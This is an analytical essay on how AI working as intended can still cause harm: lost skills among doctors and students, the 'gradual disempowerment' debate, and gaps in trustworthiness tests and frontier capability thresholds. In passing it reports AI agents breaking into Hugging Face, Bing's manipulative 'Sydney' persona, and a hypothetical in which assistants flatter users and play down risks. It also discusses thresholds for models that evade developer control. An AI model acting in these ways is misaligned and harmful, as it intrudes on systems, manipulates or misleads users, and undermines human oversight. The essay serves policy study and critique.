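The Norwegian trial is too small to show that no skill was lost. Its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital adopted AI. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

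Even if the Polish result is right, patients as a group could gain from software that works better than it did there. Suppose the software raises detection to 33%, while doctors' rate without it falls from 28% to 22%. More patients than before would have their adenomas found as long as doctors use it in at least 55% of colonoscopies, but patients whose doctor has to work without it would be worse off.

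This calculation leaves out the doctor's other job of catching the software's mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that people can safely give up some abilities but need to keep those their role requires. It calls this "governable dependence". A doctor responsible for the result of a colonoscopy has to be able to notice a growth the software missed. If she no longer can, her supervision adds little, even though she is still formally in charge.

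### Students who learn with an AI tutor

Students who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which a random half of about 150 students got access to an AI support system earlier than the rest. While only this half had access, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam that everyone took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for earlier results, though this difference could be due to chance. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought these students were ahead.

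Liu and colleagues report a clearer loss in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026). In their randomised trial across 30 instructors at an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

A trial in Sierra Leone found nearly the reverse. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.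 Google has an interest in this result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests.

The difference plausibly comes from how students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, a teacher introduced each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%, and students mainly wanted an answer in only 5% of conversations. A student alone with a chatbot the night before a deadline has much more reason to ask for the answer. Both systems may be doing what their deployers want, but a student who gets answers skips the practice.

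The students in the trials also had different alternatives to the AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so even a mediocre tutor could add a lot, while an American undergraduate who relies on a chatbot may be neglecting lectures, textbooks and classmates. Final grades are also a rougher measure than a common test, because they often mix coursework with exams and depend on how each instructor marks. The trials differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference accounts for the gap.

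Other trials suggest that a university setting does not explain it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI into their own courses, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not have used AI to answer them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI during a single study session raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It reports an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other studies. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that score, but nobody broke them in the second session.

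On this evidence, AI usually helps students learn a little, and Liu and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about some ways of providing it. The gains are uneven. In Sierra Leone, the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a student's starting level, so a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Most of these trials last a few months at most, so they cannot show whether people who grow up with AI tutors will be able to work without them.

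### How people could lose influence

Students have less reason to learn a job if they expect software to be doing it by the time they graduate, and employers have less reason to train them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment". This makes people easier to replace later, because fewer of them can do the work. The paper argues that many such steps, each sensible for whoever takes it, could leave humanity unable to steer its own institutions, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

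Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere, but this influence can weaken when institutions need them less. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, so a general strike threatens most of its budget. If taxes on AI companies came to supply 90% of revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 10%, and the strikers would have much less leverage even with the same rights.

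As historical evidence for this premise, Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and soldiers. They also point to "rentier states", which rely on oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens. In the Gulf, money largely flows from the state to its citizens. Most Gulf governments employed more than 60% of their national workforce in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026). But these cases mostly show how states develop when they have never needed to tax their people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so an established democracy may not decay just because its revenue comes from sources other than its citizens.

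The next premise is that competent AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues forecast that AI will compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new tasks workers would otherwise move to. They forecast that a government could then collect taxes from AI companies, police its population with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons, and have AI draft and interpret its laws. Employers already seem to be hiring fewer beginners for some kinds of office work, but no large institution can yet do without people, and by the paper's figures about 60% of American GDP still goes to pay for labour.

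Competition is expected to make it hard for companies and countries to avoid replacing people with AI. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that does not, and a country that keeps people in military command may fear one that has automated it. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers that do not apply to software. The pressure may begin well before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with other people who have AI assistants.

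The incentive to replace workers is well established, and in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms follow it even when doing so hurts the firms themselves. It is less clear that competition also rewards giving up control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that an investor can let AI systems run her business with no oversight and still own the profits.

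Delegation to AI could also weaken human influence over culture. Ideas have spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could spread without depending on healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it falls far short of people losing control of their culture.

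Losses in one area are expected to cause losses in the others. If AI makes companies richer and workers poorer, the companies can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades, and win rules and attitudes that favour more automation. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people who used to fund the state would then depend on it and have little to withhold if it ignored them.

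Companies clearly use money to influence politics. It is much harder to establish whether the links between economy, culture and state would mostly make things worse, because the same links let voters regulate companies and let public opinion restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues show that the spiral is possible, but it would require strong links, and they don't estimate how strong each one is.

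If all the premises hold, people could live comfortably but decide little. In a more severe version, they could not afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people regularly delegate decisions while keeping the means to take them back, so disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose those means for good. Today's reliance on chatbots, however widespread it becomes, is therefore weak evidence for the argument.

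### Voters and owners keep legal control

Critics have replied that human control does not depend on human labour. If AI systems earn no wages, Davidson argues, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do, governments can tax those wages. People with money would also still shape culture through what they buy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that AI may come to control a large part of the economy, but predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

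This reply depends on courts and police continuing to enforce property rights and election results for people whom the state no longer needs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. It also depends on today's owners keeping their wealth. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People's tastes also partly depend on what they watch and read. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit calls ignoring where preferences come from the Achilles heel of most purely economic solutions.

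The reply also applies much better to owners and officials than to everyone else, as Davidson accepts. He thinks the paper's mechanisms could well take power from most people but would leave it with a small group of capital owners, executives and politicians. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The difference between these outcomes may be little comfort to people who own no capital, since they could lose power either way.

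### AI could strengthen human oversight

AI might also help people to govern. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI could enable far more citizens to take part in public debate than can now. For example, thousands of residents could discuss a town's budget while AI summarises their arguments and answers their questions. Kulveit and colleagues also call for faster and more representative democratic processes.

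This depends on citizens continuing to think for themselves. The paper on deliberation warns that people who let chatbots form their opinions may reason less well on their own, and that officials may be tempted to use AI to persuade people rather than help them decide. It recommends offering several options instead of one, keeping AI assistance optional and making it slightly less convenient. These safeguards take time, so they also depend on governments accepting slower decisions when rivals do not.

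Davidson questions whether people need to make decisions themselves, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that understood what they wanted could get them more of it. If control means getting the results they want, people can gain control by handing over decisions. That standard is reasonable for a claims clerk or a tax office, but it is harder to apply to a whole society, because someone has to judge whether the results are good, and people may lose the skill to do so when they stop making decisions.

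### Trustworthy advisers could give warning

Davidson's other main reply is that the people in charge would foresee the danger. Dozens of people run the few governments and companies that lead in AI. If developers know how to make AI do what its users want, these leaders can ask truthful and extremely capable assistants where current policies will lead. They do not want to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Because the process is gradual, society would also have years to study it and respond, time it might not have in a sudden takeover.

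This assumes that the alignment problem is solved, so that advisers are honest about slow and uncertain dangers as well as facts anyone can check. It also assumes that people want to hear bad news and that competitors trust one another enough to slow down. Leaders who all get the same accurate warning may still race, just as the firms that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automate too much even though they foresee the result.

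Davidson tries to make the best case for the other side by describing a world in which these assumptions fail without anyone losing control of an AI system. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, because those sell best. People come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects, partly because that belief justifies what they are already doing. A shrinking minority pays for truthful advice, and others dismiss their warnings as snobbery. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

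Kulveit answers in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal AI representatives would probably help, and the original paper recommends developing them, but he does not think they are enough. An assistant can represent a shop worker's interests faithfully in a negotiation and still get her little if she has nothing the other side needs.

### Whether people would resist

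All these replies come from people who reason mainly about incentives. Jedlička, a philosopher of the social sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and they may do so long before AI can replace them, because they expect it to. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from this expectation, not only from the technology.

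This objection has some historical support, but it assumes that resistance works. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it may stop working, since a government with good enough surveillance could prevent protests before they start, and a strike achieves little against an employer that does not need its workers. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on people. But the harm is also hardest to see at that stage, because each delegated task has gone well.

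## What tests of trustworthiness capture and miss

Most tests of an AI system check whether a delegated task has gone well. An insurer that plans to use software to handle claims will want to know how often the software makes mistakes, whether it treats some customers worse than others, and how easily someone could break into it. Governments group these qualities under the term "trustworthiness". The insurer can learn a lot about the software from tests of these qualities, but almost nothing about what will happen to claims clerks once every insurer has bought it. Governments have not simply overlooked this problem, since their lists of these qualities mention effects on society.

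### Seven characteristics and seven requirements

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

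The European list is older. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, set out seven requirements in its ethics guidelines of 2019. A year later it turned them into an assessment list, a long questionnaire for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The American and European lists overlap heavily:

| NIST characteristic | Closest EU requirement | What a tester might check |
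|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | How often the system is wrong |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Whether it endangers life, health or property |
| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Whether attackers can get in, and how it recovers |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency | Whether records show who decided what |
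| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Whether users can find out why it gave an answer |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Whether it reveals personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Whether it errs more often for some groups |
| No separate entry | Human agency and oversight | Whether a person can overrule it |
| No separate entry | Societal and environmental well-being | Whether it affects jobs, democracy or the environment |

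NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use". Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

### How a property becomes a test

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its software is reliable. It first defines the software's task as deciding simple household claims according to the policy. It then tests the software on 1,000 past claims that experienced clerks have decided. The software disagrees with the clerks on 60, an error rate of 6%, which is above the 3% limit the insurer had set. The developer finds that many of the mistakes involve badly lit photographs, retrains the software, and reduces the errors to 20, or 2%.

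The software now passes, but an average can hide a problem, so NIST suggests breaking results down by group. If 8 of the 20 errors were among 100 claims in Spanish, the error rate is 8% for those claims and 1.3% for the rest. The developer then works on reducing that gap. But equal error rates would not be enough to make the software fair. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

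Tests of other properties have the same form. To assess security, testers attack the software and count how often they succeed. The developer then fixes the flaws they found. In each case, someone specifies what the system should do, measures how far it departs from that, and reduces the departure.

This is a good way to catch failures, which were by far the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample of incidents. A similar test could have exposed the mistakes in the Arkansas home-care algorithm before anyone lost hours of care. But the insurer still has to decide what to measure and how many errors are too many. NIST leaves both decisions to human judgement and warns that the characteristics of trustworthiness can conflict. For example, techniques that protect customers' privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse.

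### How a system can pass every test and still do harm

The 2% error rate describes one program doing one job, so it would be the same whether one insurer used the program or all of them did. But what happens to the clerks depends heavily on how many insurers use it.

Suppose a country has 50 insurers with 200 claims clerks each, and a tenth of clerks leave their jobs every year. If one insurer buys the software and dismisses 100 clerks, the other 49 have about 980 vacancies that year, nearly ten for each dismissed clerk. If all 50 buy it and dismiss 100 clerks each, there are about 500 vacancies among the 5,000 remaining jobs, or one for every ten dismissed clerks. The software's test report is the same in both cases. How badly the clerks fare also depends on institutions such as unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, which no test of the software examines.

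Improving a property that these tests measure can make the harm worse. If an insurer's software gets 6% of claims wrong, the insurer may need clerks to check every decision. Once the error rate falls to 2%, the insurer may check only the large claims and dismiss most of the clerks. Similarly, a hiring tool shared by five firms can do better on a test of validity than the firms' own recruiters and still leave many more good applicants without an offer from any of the five.

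Crash tests have the same limitation. A car gets the same result whether it is the only car on the road or one of a million, so crash tests cannot predict traffic jams. They are still worth doing, but a city that wants to know about congestion has to count traffic.

The argument does not cover harms that are visible inside one organisation. Starbucks could have counted how many days' notice Jannette Navarro got without knowing what other chains were doing. A hospital can check how well its doctors find growths when the detection software is off, as researchers did in Poland. A tester could find such harms by examining the staff as well as the software.

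A more reliable system may displace more clerks and still leave workers as a whole better off. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this can happen when excellent software saves enough money to create demand for other work. A reliability score cannot show whether workers will gain or lose overall.

### When a system has no intended purpose

A test that begins with the intended use can only be applied to a system that has one. EU product law also depends on products having an intended use, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. For instance, manufacturers of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground, have to meet one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. In consumer law, purpose can also determine whether a sale is valid. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres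 taller than advertised. The difference would not have invalidated most pony sales, but this buyer wanted the pony for competitions with a height limit.

The EU's AI Act applies this approach to software. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That purpose helps determine whether the law treats the system as high-risk and how accurate it must be. Boine and Rolnick examined the draft of June 2023, which did not require testing beyond what was necessary for the intended purpose. They suggest that, for a program that sorts CVs, checking for bias against protected groups might be enough. A developer could then ignore what happens when every employer buys the same program. The final Act, adopted in 2024, dropped that limit but still requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics suited to each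 system's intended purpose.

General-purpose models do not fit this scheme. OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-4 chess, but the model learned the basics, probably because its training data included descriptions of games. Researchers have used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. When a model can do so many things that nobody planned, a tester cannot say how far it departs from its purpose. Lawmakers added provisions for such models late in the drafting, after ChatGPT's release, and the final Act gives developers of these models separate duties.

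In *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to the enormous range of possible outputs. In one of their examples, a rule-based program translates a gender-neutral Hungarian sentence about a doctor with "he/she", while a neural translation system chooses "he". They propose that developers formally specify the requirements of each application or field. In effect, this would again give a general-purpose model an intended purpose for each use.

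That should help testers find biased translations, but it would not help a translator whose clients left because the machine's translations were good enough. The lack of a single purpose makes testing harder, but it does not explain why tests miss harm from systems that work as intended, since the Starbucks scheduling program had a clear purpose. General-purpose models do add a complication, because much of the testing falls to thousands of deployers, each of whom checks its own use, and none sees the combined effect.

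Boine and Rolnick also criticise what they see as the AI Act's assumption that AI harms only individuals. They cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that election interference and polarisation harm society as a whole. Much of the harm can also come from how people use a system. For example, a program may produce only a risk score, but a judge may trust it too much. Boine and Rolnick therefore want regulators to assess the people and the software together.

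### What the frameworks say about society

Societal and environmental well-being is one of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The assessment list includes questions on whether a system affects jobs and working arrangements, whether the organisation has consulted workers and their representatives, and whether the system could deskill the workforce. If so, the organisation should say what it has done about it. The list also includes a question on whether anyone has assessed effects beyond the system's users, including on society at large.

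An insurer that answered the questionnaire honestly would have to report that its clerks' jobs were at risk, but it would not have to estimate how many. The questionnaire is a voluntary self-assessment with no failing result, and the AI Act's preamble describes the seven requirements as non-binding.

NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI do not include effects on society, but the rest of its framework covers them. NIST recognises that risks can arise from a system's social context and its interactions with other AI systems, so it does not regard trustworthiness as purely technical. Organisations that follow the framework should document a system's potential effects on society and the planet, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and decide whether to go ahead. They should also ask whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the job.

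NIST's framework is much less definite about measurement. Organisations set their own tolerance for risk, and if they cannot or will not measure something, they may document that instead. NIST recommends stopping development and deployment when "severe harms are actually occurring", but each organisation must judge whether lost jobs are that severe.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile to its *AI Risk Management Framework* for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The framework's web page presents the profile's recommendations as actions that organisations can match to their own goals and priorities. The profile covers 12 risks, including threats to information integrity and homogenization, which mainly means that a model's outputs are too uniform, in ways that make them wrong or biased. One recommended action is to check that training data are not too uniform and do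 not contain too much AI-generated material.

A developer can do that, and it may keep a model's answers from becoming less varied. But it would not show whether novelists who use several different chatbots are writing more similar stories. Much of the advice on information integrity concerns tracing where content came from. A company could follow this advice well and still add to a different harm, because provenance records can make a bystander's unsigned video less credible.

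The profile also mentions algorithmic monoculture and effects on labour markets as examples of risks that extend beyond any one organisation, but its list of 12 risks has no entry for labour markets.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a voluntary guide written at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for developers of the largest models. They expanded its coverage of labour market disruption in the January 2025 version, and they also warn of correlated bias, in which the same bias affects a large part of the population at once. They want developers to consult people whose livelihoods a system alters, set limits on the risks they will accept, and track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. They also recommend that developers revisit the most important steps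 before each major decision to build or release a model.

Under this approach, harm could have a consequence, because a developer could decide not to release a model that exceeds the limit. But the developer chooses the limit, judges whether the model exceeds it, and loses revenue if it withholds the model. It may also lack the information to make that judgement. Barrett and colleagues sensibly assign each assessment to organisations that know more than others in the supply chain. A developer knows how people use its model, but payroll companies and government statisticians, who are outside that chain, have the best records of who lost a job or never got one.

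Economic analysis could fill part of the gap. According to Barrett and colleagues, the playbook for NIST's framework lists econometric evaluation as one way to assess impacts. But the Stanford researchers had payroll data on millions of workers and still did not claim to have measured AI's effect on employment, and a single insurer's analysts would have far less data.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

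In July 2025, the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. As of August 2026, NIST was still working on the revision. Deleting these references could make organisations less likely to look for some effects on society, though it would not change how anyone measures an error rate. The instruction also shows how easily a government can drop a concern from guidance that has no legal force.

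NIST has been developing tests that cover more of what happens outside the laboratory. Its ARIA programme set out to combine tests of models with field tests, and planned new metrics for "technical and societal robustness". In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for assessing AI systems' real-world effects, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation using the method starts from its own objectives and designs tests to match. An insurer could include its clerks' skills among those objectives, but the method does not require it to.

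These projects still assess one organisation's use of AI at a time. The international testing standard that NIST outlined in 2025 is also meant to help people design tests "for specific systems and cases".

The agency discusses society-wide effects most directly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divided the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six kinds, one of which covers large-scale impacts, including whether a system promotes human flourishing.

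Researchers found that monitors lacked established metrics for societal harms, and that logs of individual incidents did not capture large-scale effects. They cite Paeth and colleagues, who asked how anyone could report a harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". For example, a young woman who never gets an interview because firms have stopped hiring beginners has been harmed but has no incident to report.

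Rao and colleagues left societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models out of their paper to keep its scope manageable. This is reasonable for a study of how to monitor systems, but those data would show many of the large-scale effects. Some workshop participants warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to find. Error rates, for example, are easy to find because a developer can calculate them in-house.

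### Where the gap lies

The harms themselves differ in what it would take to assess them:

| Harm | Where it appears | How to measure it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors or clerks lose skills | EU assessment list | Test them without the software | The deployer |
| Ideas become less varied | NIST's generative AI profile | Compare work by many people, and answers from several models | Developers, for their own models; researchers |
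| Images and text become weaker evidence | NIST's generative AI profile | Audit how much content is synthetic and how well people recognise it | Platforms and researchers |
| Employers hire fewer beginners | EU assessment list, for effects on work generally; Barrett and colleagues, for labour market disruption | Compare hiring across occupations and firms | Payroll companies and statistics agencies |

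Each of these harms falls under a concern in at least one framework, so the complaint that the lists ignore society is mostly wrong. The complaint is fairer when applied only to NIST's seven characteristics, which many people will read without the rest of the framework.

The criticism of measurement is stronger. Researchers have measured all four harms, at least roughly, but mostly with methods from medicine, psychology and economics rather than software testing. The EU questionnaire and NIST's framework give organisations little help in choosing between these methods, and set no threshold at which a loss of skill or a fall in hiring becomes unacceptable.

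Better use of the existing frameworks could capture much of what tests now miss about harms inside one organisation. A hospital, for example, could answer the EU's existing question about deskilling by regularly testing its doctors without the software. It would also need to decide in advance how large a drop in detection it would tolerate.

Even perfect testing methods would not detect a fall in hiring across an industry, because organisations assess one program in one firm at a time. A tester would not learn how many other firms had adopted the program or what had happened to their staff. Even if every insurer answered every question truthfully, they would not know how many clerks were competing for each vacancy.

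An insurer that did know might still have little reason to act, since in the situation *The AI Layoff Trap* describes, a firm that holds back alone only makes itself worse off. The decision that Barrett and colleagues ask developers to make before release can prevent a harm that one developer controls, but preventing this harm would require a decision by someone with authority over all the firms.

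## What capability thresholds capture and miss

AI developers sometimes hold back work on a model because it has become too capable. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

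The limit Astra was approaching is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI has no comparable limit for lost jobs or declining skills. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and most such efforts were voluntary. Laws in California, New York and the EU also build on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so their omissions matter beyond the companies that wrote them.

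### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from an outcome to prevent, such as terrorists releasing a known pathogen. It then describes how a good enough model could contribute, by teaching someone with basic scientific training how to make such a weapon. Experts write tests of that ability, using problems that come up in the laboratory, for example. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get out of it.

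If the model scores above a preset level, senior staff review the evidence and decide whether it has crossed the threshold. A model that reaches the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, a model could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level.

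OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The danger must meet five conditions:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the model to cause the harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model's ability closely track the danger.
- Severe: the harm could be as large as the definition requires.
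- Net new: nobody could cause it on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Suppose AI costs 2 million workers $20,000 a year each for five years. The total loss of $200 billion would be enough to count as severe harm. But the losses would build up gradually and governments could compensate the workers, so the harm would probably fail OpenAI's last condition, that it be instantaneous or irremediable. Slow harm could still meet that condition if people gradually lost their influence over governments and could not get it back, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. OpenAI would still need a model test whose results closely tracked this danger, and nobody has one.

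The main companies set thresholds for different dangers:

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Include chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research | AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improved between 2018 and 2024 |
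| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that could undermine human control | The model can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm |

These frameworks change often. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework. Revisions can loosen or tighten the commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A revision in April 2026 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

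### What the law counts as systemic or catastrophic

The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its most advanced capabilities could have a significant impact on the EU market, because of how widely people use it or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread on a large scale. The definition does not require a single disaster, a minimum number of deaths or a hostile user. The Act's preamble lists harm to democratic processes and economic security as examples.

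Job losses could therefore count, but only if they come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That excludes a lot of harm from AI that works as intended. A company can replace call-centre workers with a chatbot several generations behind the best, and Starbucks sent baristas home early without using a general-purpose model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is narrower in practice. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also look for other systemic risks. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is organised around the same four risks and likewise provides for additional ones "specific to the model's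 capabilities". But developers have to assess a danger such as unemployment only if they decide that it belongs on the list.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves much less room for gradual harm. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things:

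- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The $200 billion in lost wages would be treated very differently under these texts:

| Text | Would the lost wages count? | Why |
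|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | Probably not | The losses are gradual, and governments could compensate workers |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Harm to society counts, but it must come from the most advanced capabilities |
| The code's four required risks | No | None of them concerns work, though a developer could add one that does |
| SB 53 | No | The losses do not come from a single incident or from any of the listed acts |

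SB 53 would cover a cyberattack that a model carried out alone and that destroyed $2 billion of property in one afternoon, but not a harm a hundred times as costly that built up gradually across many small incidents. That is a defensible choice for a law about emergencies, but it makes coverage depend less on how large a harm is than on whether it happens all at once.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet its obligations under both laws. The document uses "systemic risk" to cover the terms in both. It covers the code's four risks, and its only figures for severe harm are 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI does not present these figures as the only way for a risk to count. Even so, a company that reads the EU's broad term alongside California's narrow one can easily end up planning mainly for sudden disasters.

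### Harm without a bad request

Capability thresholds trigger safeguards that are poorly suited to harm from AI working as intended. OpenAI describes three ways to stop malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use to catch people who evade the refusals, and limiting access to people it trusts. In 2024 Anthropic planned a similar system, with controls on who could use a model, programs that screened prompts and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways of evading these safeguards.

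Suppose 50 insurers each ask a model to check 1,000 claims a day. A perfect misuse filter would let all 50,000 requests through, because every insurer has a legitimate reason to ask. Refusing to help an attacker might prevent a massacre, but if the model refused to check a claim, a clerk would check it instead, and the insurer would soon buy a different model. The clerks lose their jobs because of the total number of requests, not because of any single request.

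Like tests of trustworthiness properties, capability tests examine one model at a time. Testers try to find the most a model can do for one determined person, but harm from intended operation often depends on how many people use the model for ordinary tasks. A model can therefore do widespread harm long before it reaches a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but by the spring of 2024, written proposals on Freelancer.com had already stopped predicting how well a worker would do the job.

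More capable models do not always cause more societal harm. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation, mediocre software can leave workers worse off than excellent software. A threshold that triggers stricter rules only as capability rises would cover the excellent software but not the mediocre software.

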